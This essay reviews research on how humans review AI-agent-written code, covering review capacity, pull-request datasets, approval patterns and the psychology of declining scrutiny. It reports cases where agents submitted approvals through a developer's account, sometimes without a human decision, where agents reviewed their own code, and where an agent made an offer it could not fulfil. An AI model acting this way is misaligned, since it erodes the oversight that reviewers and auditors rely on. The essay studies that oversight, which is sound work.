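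Hiring is a slow way to add review capacity. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. If only two of the eight developers in the earlier example understand the payment system, the team has 16 hours a week to review changes to it, even if the other six have time to spare. A new employee adds little review capacity until they have learned that part of the program, and experienced colleagues have to spend time teaching them.

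Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. The figures depend on the model's assumptions over five years, but an executive who believes them will want faster approvals. As Woodruff notes, a team can speed up approvals by making changes easier to understand or by checking them less, and approval times wouldn't show which it had done.

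### Why much more code yields only a little more software

If people have to process code before anyone can use it, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Chen and Stratton found this pattern at the firm level. In the August version of their paper, they detected no significant rise in completed tasks and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. In the November version, they estimated a rise of 13.7%, which they describe as borderline.

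Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured the same loss across successive stages of production. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced on average 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions of a program that people install.

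Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage's output must be combined with human effort at the next. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values, a surplus of code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

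The standard formula for such a combination, with equal weights for simplicity, is

output = (½·X^r + ½·H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

X is the material arriving from the previous stage, and H is the human effort applied to it. With σ = 0.25, r is −3. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling X alone raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited X would raise it only to 1.26. Doubling both raises it to 2. The equal weights are invented, and different weights would change the limit, but with H fixed, output has a limit whenever σ is below 1. Agents can raise output past that limit only by reducing the human effort each piece of code needs.

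The estimate doesn't show how much of the bottleneck is review. Human effort in the model also includes deciding what to build, fitting the pieces together and preparing a release, and some developers may not have wanted to release more. Demirer and colleagues also derived the 0.25 from the shrinking gains, so it describes that pattern and isn't separate evidence of its cause. Chen and Stratton's direct measurements of review time are better evidence on that point.

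The two studies also differ widely in their estimates of how much extra code there is. Demirer and colleagues found 17.3 times as much code, but they mostly observed public projects, including those of occasional programmers, for whom the tools made the most difference. Chen and Stratton found 44% more across whole adopting firms, where some employees hardly use the tools. For a company planning its review capacity, 44% is the safer starting point, although a team whose members all use agents heavily should expect more.

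### Shallower review and changes without a human reader

At one company, output grew so fast that reviewers could not keep up by working a little more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software business whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to the target in the tenth month, and by then its own labels marked about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

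Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The added ones were larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

These results look quite different from the Jellyfish data, where reviews were slower and had more comments. The size of the increase may partly explain the difference. A firm can absorb 36% more pull requests by moving some people from coding to review, but it will struggle to do the same with 100% more. The company that He and colleagues studied also had a public target for merged pull requests but none for review quality. This is only one company, though, and a manager elsewhere might have handled the same growth differently.

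Despite the lighter review, the rates at which developers reverted (undid) merged changes or had to fix them afterwards stayed flat. The agents may have been writing code good enough to need less review, or the earlier, closer reviews may not have been preventing many such failures. Reverts also reflect only problems that somebody notices and traces to a particular change. With twice as many pull requests, a flat rate still means about twice as many reverts.

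*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the first figure in particular deserves some caution.

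### What reviewers report about the load

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers how they were coping. They first interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their especially heavy review loads. Then, between 29 July and 21 August 2026, they surveyed a random sample of people at the company who had recently commented on code, and received 2,590 responses to 28,130 invitations. Only some respondents were asked about problems with review, so each of those results is based on 638 to 905 people, and each comparison with the time before AI-assisted writing is based on about 240 to 320.

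Size was the most common complaint, with 47% of respondents encountering overly large changes at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often than before, and 13% said less often. Respondents also felt pressure to review faster, with 41% feeling it at least half the time. Of those asked whether keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder or easier, 56% said harder and 22% said easier.

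The load seems to affect how people review. In the survey, 35% said they regularly reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted; 47% said this had become more frequent, and 19% said it had become less frequent. More than half of the respondents also agreed that they felt more drained by review than before and had less patience and focus for it. Some of the hurry comes from authors, of whom one interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

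Agents also mean that reviewers can no longer reasonably save time by reading a reliable colleague's pull requests less closely, because the colleague may not have written the code. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny once reserved for an intern's. If others feel the same, the time needed to review each line has increased along with the number of lines.

The percentages are rough estimates. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable responses. People annoyed about review may have been more willing to answer, and the most overloaded may not have had time. The comparisons with the past depend on respondents' memory. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as too large or thorough enough, so someone who has become more worried about agent-written code may feel less thorough even if they read as closely as before.

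The respondents' complaints were selective, however. While 20% said that missing context in the description of a change had become more common, 47% said it had become rarer, and the respondents reported no clear change in how often authors failed to show adequate testing. Measurements also support their complaint about size, including Meta's figures and a DX analysis that found a 64% increase in the size of the median pull request. Their reports of shallower reading have less outside support. Even if those reports are accurate, a survey cannot measure how many defects the reviewers missed as a result, because the reviewers don't know.

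## What pull-request records show about human review of agent-written code

Researchers can use public records to partly check what reviewers report about themselves. GitHub keeps the comments, approvals and merge time of every pull request in a public project, so researchers can compare how people review agents' code with how they review one another's. The records don't show whether a reviewer who left no comment read the change, and reviewers often left no comments long before coding agents arrived.

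*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024), a conference paper on five large software projects, compares reviews with and without comments. LGTM is short for "looks good to me", and the "smell" is a superficial review. According to Voss's blog essay *The Merge Is the Signature*, the paper found that reviewers approved 64.7% of the pull requests without a comment, and that those reviews showed the smell about 3.5 times as often as reviews with comments. Developers also pushed more new commits after approvals without comments, so they merged some code the reviewer had not approved.

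With a baseline that high, we learn little from finding that half or even two thirds of agents' pull requests draw no comment. Projects also differ greatly in how much their members write down. We need to compare agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) produced in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Most studies of review use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that indicate a project's popularity). Only this subset includes the comments, approvals and diffs.

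The AIDev data is dated and covers agents unevenly. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the pull requests in its smaller part date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, when coding agents were new to most projects. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex, or 65% of the total, and only 459 from Claude Code. An average across agents in AIDev therefore mostly describes Codex as people used it in mid-2025.

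It is also hard to tell which pull requests agents wrote. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that agents are identified in AIDev by their accounts, by labels that their software adds, and by traces in the commit data. An agent that leaves none of these marks looks like a person. One team checked AIDev's comparison sample of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests and removed 1,044 (16%) because bots or AI agents had created them.

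The most important limit for studying review is that some agents open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code do this, and they produced 71% of the pull requests in the smaller part. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a developer who reads every line Codex wrote before merging it can't record an approval. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 24.2% of the agents' pull requests received a formal review and 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but some of that apparent neglect results from GitHub's rules.

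### Who comments on agents' work

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people from the same repositories. They cleaned the human sample before matching it with the agents' pull requests, which left 9,616 by agents and 5,574 by people.

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
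| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| *Of those with a recorded review:* | | |
| Only agents took part | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Only people took part | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Both took part | 34.3% | 21.9% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. These participation rates don't support the popular claim that agents' work slips past human reviewers. However, a person reviewing an agent's change usually shared the thread with agents, and agents wrote 72% of all comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 56% on people's.

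Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. They sorted the comments using text patterns, which agreed with hand labels 96.5% of the time on 800 comments. If we leave out instructions to agents and routine commands to other software, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request, about 42% fewer than the 0.74 they wrote per human one.

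This difference may reflect how reviewers word their comments rather than how closely they read the code. A reviewer who finds a bug in a colleague's code may explain what is wrong, while one who examines an agent's code just as closely and finds the same bug may only tell the agent to fix it. The remaining comments aren't all criticism either, since that category also includes "lgtm", "done" and "thanks". Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, either of which could account for some of the gap.

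Duma and colleagues probably also missed some reviews. They analysed 39,122 comments on agents' pull requests, exactly the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev stores approvals in a second table, with 28,875 entries, and comments on particular lines in a third, with 19,450. If they used only the first table, a reviewer who approved a change or criticized one line of it without joining the general discussion would count as absent. They warn that a pull request without comments may have been silently approved.

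In the same study, 61.4% of all 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review, and a person took part in only 15.9%. People quote these figures without mentioning that a person took part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests in repositories that also supplied human ones. The rate of human participation therefore differed by 14 percentage points depending on which repositories were counted, but by less than one point between agent and human authors.

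### Review after mid-2025

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* mainly studies what developers write about review, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) began it with an analysis of data they collected from GitHub rather than AIDev. They sampled repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and retrieved the full history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. These histories included more than 2.5 million pull requests.

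Half of the agents' pull requests (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. The difference was much smaller for pull requests merged without any human review, which made up 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's in the average project. The two measures can differ because a reviewer can approve without commenting, and because the second gives each project equal weight regardless of its number of pull requests.

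Across all the repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed near 14%. AIDev's data ends in the summer of 2025, before most of that decline, so studies that use it describe a period when projects merged agents' work without human review unusually often. Median merge times also rose between May 2025 and early 2026, from about 20 minutes to two to three hours for agent pull requests and from five hours to eight for human-written ones.

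Despite the apparent conflict, this can be true alongside the habituation that Yu, Jia and colleagues reported, because more pull requests may get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a person appeared in the thread, and a single remark was enough to count.

Projects that skipped review seem to have chosen which changes to skip. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the rate of unreviewed merges for agents' work was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's work, the rate ranged from 8% to 14%. Leaving tests unreviewed is risky because reviewers of other changes rely on passing tests, and a test that checks nothing always passes, even though a bad test can't itself crash the product.

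*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research repositories belonging to 224 organizations. Pull requests that involved AI were less likely to get a formal review from a second person, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysts weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users can produce much of it. Review rates were lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests got such a review, down from about 50% in early 2024.

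### Whether the person who directed the agent counts as a reviewer

All these rates depend on whether the agent counts as the author of the code or as a tool, like a compiler or a spelling checker. When a developer asks an agent for a feature, reads the result and merges it, a second party has reviewed the change only if the agent counts as the author. Otherwise, the developer has approved their own work.

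Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review, and averaged the shares across projects.

| People who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent-written pull requests that received independent review depends on whether the agent is counted as the author or as a tool. It is 65.5% if the agent is the author and 25.4% if it is a tool, compared with 48% for human-written pull requests. The data give no reason to prefer either way of counting.

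Treating the agent as the developer's tool is better for catching bad changes, because some faults start in the request. Suppose a shop wants to offer free shipping on orders of at least 50, but the developer asks the agent for "more than 50". The agent will write what the developer asked for, and the developer will see what they expected in the diff. A colleague who knows the shop's policy might notice the mistake. GitHub's approval rules are consistent with this approach, since they bar the person who assigned a task to Copilot from approving the result.

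Review by the person who launched the agent is still useful. The launcher didn't write the code, so they may read it with fresher eyes than an ordinary author would. They also know best what the request meant, which makes them a good judge of whether the agent followed instructions. But if nobody else reads the change, only one person learns how the new code works, and review is also meant to spread that knowledge.

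In popular open-source projects in 2025, one developer usually handled an agent's pull request alone. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of agents' pull requests from May to July of that year. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, fixed it and merged it. The share rises to nearly nine in ten if we include cases where that developer changed nothing.

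### What an approval can hide

An approval from a second account may not come from a second person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined approvals at Bashi AI, a London start-up whose three engineers, including Manji as technical lead, build software for credit funds. The company was preparing for a security audit and had chosen to offer approval of every change by someone other than its author as evidence of control.

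From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main codebase, excluding routine updates by a bot. On GitHub, every one had passed the required tests and had an approval from a second account. But transcripts that Manji kept of the agents' sessions show that for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried marks of agent authorship, although GitHub displayed the author and approver as two people.

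Manji had made the decision on some of those 71 approvals and told an agent to submit them, but had left the decision on others to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell how many lacked a human decision. Many of the agents' approvals went through a script that checked only whether every test on the latest version had passed, though an agent had also reviewed the code beforehand.

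Engineers' accounts had approved the other 192. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review". The engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post, usually after reading much of the diff but not all of it. A long review is therefore weak evidence that the engineer spent a long time reading the diff. On 14 October, one engineer's account approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters.

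A count of approvals can also miss real scrutiny. In October an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub logged both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both before the condition was met. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to fix one of them. A formal request for changes could have blocked the merges.

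The same engineer caught another problem by running an agent's code instead of only reading it. A test that had passed on the shared test system failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine, and the team fixed the problem before merging. Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they checked a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

The paper covers one small company over two weeks, and the person who directed the agents also chose the incidents and wrote the paper, so it can't show how common agent-submitted approvals are. But an agent's approval can be recorded as a person's wherever agents use people's accounts, as three of the five agents in AIDev do. Some of the "human" comments in the larger studies may also have come from agents.

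### Signs of closer review

Other evidence suggests that agent-written code gets more attention, at least after a conversation has started. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 GitHub projects. Conversations that a person started ran 11.8% longer if an agent had written the code. This fits the rise in comments and revisions that Chen and Stratton found at firms that adopted agents.

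The 11.8% increase is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count also includes the agent's replies, some of which create work without improving the code. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move part of a change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where that pull request was, the agent said it could not create pull requests.

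Human reviewers also commented differently on agents' code. When they opened a conversation about another person's code, 31% of their first comments sought to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for agents' code. They were nearly three times as likely to give an agent a suggestion without asking a question or explaining what was wrong. Conversations about agents' code therefore contain fewer of the questions that help reviewers understand a change, which the reviewers Bacchelli and Bird studied had called the hardest part of the job. Perhaps reviewers don't expect a useful answer about an agent's reasons.

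Zhong and colleagues had only 6,519 human-started conversations about agents' code to compare with 116,874 about people's. They identified authors by account, so code that Codex or Claude Code submitted through a developer's account probably counted as human-written. A more important limitation is that the study includes only changes that drew a comment on at least one line. If reviewers approve most of an agent's changes with little scrutiny and no comments, then argue at length over the rest, the study would show longer conversations even though agents' code was getting less review overall.

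In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that developers merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset within a minute of their creation. The median change in that group was 68 lines, so a reviewer would have had to read more than 4,000 lines an hour to finish it in that time, which is far too fast for real review.

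But Codex accounts for about 98% of these instant merges. Developers merged 42.9% of its pull requests within a minute, compared with 2.9% of Claude's, 1.0% of Devin's and 0.1% of Copilot's. Because Codex uses the developer's account, many of those developers may have read the work before opening the pull request and merged it as a formality. Copilot opens pull requests itself, so developers are more likely to read its work afterwards. The timestamps prove that nobody read the instantly merged changes carefully on the pull-request page, but they don't show whether anyone had read them earlier.

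Developers accepted 68.7% of the pull requests that took longer than a minute. They evidently weren't approving everything, although a rejected pull request may also be one that the person who launched it gave up on. Dao and colleagues say that agents often fail when a reviewer asks for revisions, and that they abandon the work. That sounds too strong given their own overall abandonment rate of 3.8%. They counted a pull request as abandoned if it was rejected, received human feedback and had no new commit for more than 14 days afterwards.

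### Whether reviewers find the faults

None of these studies could measure a detection rate, and the number of comments is a poor substitute. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that number from what was visible when a pull request opened, including its size, description and type of change. They had only modest success, and suspect that the number depends a lot on who is available and how each team works. A change may get many comments simply because reviewers on that project comment often.

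The tone of the comments isn't a reliable guide either. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) examined both code quality and reviewers' sentiment, and its title suggests that the problem is redundancy, with agents writing new code where they could have used what the project already had. Agarwal and colleagues cite the study among work on people who judge code by how readable or plausible it looks, or by whether it passes its tests, instead of by whether it is correct. Such a reader would easily miss redundancy. A duplicate function can be tidy and pass every test, and the diff doesn't show the older function, so the reviewer has to know already that it exists.

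Knowing that an AI wrote the code may make people more careful. Li and colleagues summarize laboratory work that used eye tracking and recorded developers' actions in their code editors. Developers who knew that a snippet was AI-generated searched and checked more and did better on some tasks, but their mental load was higher. Working on a short snippet in a laboratory is easier than reviewing the fifteenth pull request of the day, and the extra load may be hard to sustain.

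Studies of GitHub records can't establish what share of defects people find when they review agent-written code without AI help. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that existing work on agents' pull requests gives limited insight into how individual reviewers assess them, and Agarwal and colleagues found few attempts to explain the patterns that studies were counting. Measuring the detection rate requires an experiment like the one by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, but with agent-written changes, in which researchers plant known defects and count how many the reviewers find. Until such experiments are done, the older figures from human-written code are the best available guide, though they may not apply to agent-written code.

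### What silence can prove

Silence on an open pull request may not mean approval. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents said their willingness to put in effort depended on factors such as a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, and a person who would answer for it after the merge. A reviewer who finds these missing may set the pull request aside without commenting. Duma and colleagues included unmerged pull requests, so some of the silence they counted could reflect reluctance to review.

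When more changes are approved without comment, the code may have improved or reviewers may be reading less carefully. Yu and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. A hypothetical example shows why pull-request records can't resolve it. Suppose a project approves 1,000 pull requests, half after careful reading and half after a glance. Careful reviewers comment on 60% of what they approve, and hurried ones on 10%, so 650 pull requests are approved without comment. That number could rise to 800 because the code improves and careful reviewers comment on only 30%, or because the code stays the same and many careful reviewers become hurried.

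| | Read carefully | Glanced at | Approved without comment | Careful share of the silent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | 500 | 650 | 31% |
| The code improves | 500 | 500 | 800 | 44% |
| Reviewers take less care | 200 | 800 | 800 | 10% |

The share of approvals that are silent rises from 65% to 80% in both cases. In one, reviewers read exactly as they did before, and a silent approval is now more likely to reflect careful reading. In the other, the reviewer only glanced at the change in nine out of ten silent approvals.

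A pull request with no review activity has no public record of anyone's judgement, which matters to an auditor or to an engineer who later needs to know why the team accepted the change. Timestamps can also show that the team merged it too soon after it was opened for anyone to have read the change on the pull-request page.

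## Why scrutiny falls as approvals accumulate

Silent approvals may mean that a reviewer who read agents' pull requests carefully in January only glances at them by July. Psychologists have several explanations for such a decline, most of them from studies of radiologists, baggage screeners and volunteers searching for shapes on a screen. The reviewer may be tired, or their mind may wander. They may no longer expect to find defects, or they may trust the agent's judgement over their own. The agent may also have improved enough that the reviewer is right to read less. A break might help a tired reviewer, but not one who has learned not to expect defects.

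### Fatigue and wandering attention

If fatigue is the cause, scrutiny should decline within a session and recover after a rest. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fregnan and colleagues gave 106 developers a review with defects in the first and last files. The developers were 64% less likely to find the defect in the last file. They also spent much less time on that file, so some may have just wanted to finish, without being tired.

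In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers refused a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. An automatic checker's results on the same commands didn't change with session length, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognize. However, the people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, and the test can't separate tiredness from a habit of clicking "yes".

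Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the classic experiments the signal appears only briefly, so anyone whose attention lapses at that moment misses it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A diff does too, so a code reviewer who notices that their mind has wandered can go back.

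Reviewers may not notice that their scrutiny is falling. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems, described staying active in a long exchange without thinking about its content. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The researchers attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

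### When defects become rare

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of searchers to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If agents submit fewer bad changes, reviewers might therefore catch a smaller share of them.

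Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the women whose images the radiologists read in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal screening were found by all six. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap, since they would probably take more care when they thought the patients were real.

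Searchers can miss more targets because they have become worse at recognizing them or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by a large amount, 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

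The mammography results are less clear-cut. In the laboratory, the false-alarm rate was 27%, which gives a threshold of −0.28 and a sensitivity of 1.79. In the clinic, the rate was 20%, which gives a threshold of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 1.37. The radiologists were more reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic, and perhaps somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, although estimates from 100 cases are rough.

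A code reviewer with a higher threshold for objecting approves more changes, both good and bad. The higher approval rate could look like growing trust, even if the reviewer could still tell good code from bad when asked to look closely.

None of these experiments used code, and the effect may be weaker in code review. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, because each confirmation that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broadened the rare category to include milder cases. A reviewer who did that would object to smaller faults as the serious ones disappeared.

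Where the effect occurs, it is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms.

Adding reviewers can cause more problems to be missed if the majority decides. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when only 10% of images contained a target, individual labellers in one condition missed more than half of the targets, and pooling their answers raised the miss rate. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 60% of problems. A majority vote of three would miss about 65%. If a single objection is enough to stop a change, as on a well-configured code platform, a problem gets through only when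 all three miss it, which would happen 22% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

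An expert who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same error without it, because some cases are hard for both people and machines. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis with physicians who didn't. Those who saw it gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, and those who didn't gave it in 40.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A code reviewer may likewise approve an agent's mistake because both misread the same ambiguous request.

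The effect is easier to see when people can do the task well alone. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. When working unaided, they misclassified 4% of the samples for which the simulated AI gave wrong advice, compared with about a third when they had its advice. Information about AI errors evidently helped, but only partly. In a later phase, participants who had received this information misclassified 15% of such samples, compared with 24% for those who had not and 6% for people who had worked unaided throughout.

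Code reviewers may be more exposed to automation bias than the radiologists were. A radiologist can form an opinion from the image and then compare it with the suggestion, but a code reviewer usually sees the agent's solution, a confidently worded description and passing tests before thinking of their own solution.

### When reading less is the right decision

All these explanations treat a decline in scrutiny as a failing, but a reviewer's time has other uses. Close reading is worth its cost only if

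p × d × H > C,

where p is the chance that the change contains a defect, d is the chance that reading finds it, H is the harm avoided by finding it before the merge, and C is the cost of reading, including whatever work the reviewer puts off.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustrative model, that an hour spent reviewing a 400-line change costs $100 and gives a 39% chance of finding a defect. The other numbers are also invented.

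| Change | Chance of a defect | Harm if missed | Expected harm avoided by reading | Worth $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature, early agent | 20% | $2,000 | $156 | Yes |
| Ordinary feature, improved agent | 5% | $2,000 | $39 | No |
| Payment system, improved agent | 5% | $50,000 | $975 | Yes |
| Ordinary feature, improved agent, with an added 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking customer data | 5% and 0.1% | $2,000 and $1,000,000 | $429 | Yes |

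In the second row the agent has improved and the reviewer should stop reading closely. In the third row the agent and defect rate are the same, but a defect does enough harm that the reviewer should keep reading closely. In the last row a very rare defect, a leak, accounts for most of the value of reading. A reviewer who judges by experience would probably get this case wrong, because they could read hundreds of changes without seeing one.

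The last row also uses the same chance of detection for the leak as for an ordinary bug. If the leak is subtle and the reviewer has only a 5% chance of spotting it, reading avoids $89 of expected harm, which is less than the reading costs. The leak is still as dangerous, so instead of spending an hour on general reading, the team should look for a test or a specialist more likely to find it.

Reviewers also choose how long to read. If every further hour catches the same proportion of what remains unfound, the best reading time is

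t = (L/k) × ln[pHk/(cL)],

where L is the number of lines, k is the constant for skill and difficulty (200 in the earlier model) and c is the cost of an hour. A negative result means that it is best not to read at all. The first three rows then call for about 1.4 hours, none, and five hours. Better agents may therefore justify more uneven reading, with most changes getting little and a few getting far more than they do now.

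Biologists have a similar rule for animals looking for food. As Wolfe explains, a berry picker should move to the next bush when the yield from the current one falls below the average for the field. He also warns that the rule could fail badly in a clinic, where a radiologist shouldn't abandon one patient's images because others offer more to find.

People adjust their effort to the time a task takes and the reward it offers, though imperfectly. Participants in *Humans trade off search costs and accuracy* weighed the time needed to find a target against their chance of judging it correctly, and earned only slightly less than the maximum. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that extra rewards for rare targets made people better at detecting them, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some people deliberately left low-priority output unchecked,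 while others realized only later that they had stopped checking.

The rational account has a weakness when the reviewer spends the time reading and someone else bears the harm from a missed error. An engineer who must finish their own work by Friday may serve their own interests by approving the payment change unread, but their employer, with $50,000 at risk, would want them to read it. The inequality also leaves out what reviewers learn about the code by reading it.

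A reviewer needs a surprisingly long record to justify reading less. After finding nothing in n similar changes, they can be about 95% confident that the chance of finding a defect in the next one is below 3/n. Reading is worthwhile when that chance exceeds C/H, so they need to read about 3H/C changes in a row without finding a defect before they can safely stop. That is 60 changes for the ordinary feature and 1,500 for the payment system.

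Those readings show only that the reviewer catches few defects by reading this way, and the code may still be bad. In the illustrative model, a reviewer who spends an hour on each 4,000-line change has a 5% chance of catching any given defect. If 50 such changes each contained one defect, the reviewer would have about an 8% chance of finding none of them, and could then mistake the result of hurried reading for evidence that the agent is reliable.

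### How repeat reviewers changed in 2025

Yu and colleagues looked for the decline in actual reviews, using AIDev data from January to July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Those people made up 16% of the reviewers but wrote 11,429 of the 16,895 reviews. Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second, and also grouped all the reviews into tenths by how many the reviewer had done before.

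| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, first and second halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approvals, first and last tenths | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes, first and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
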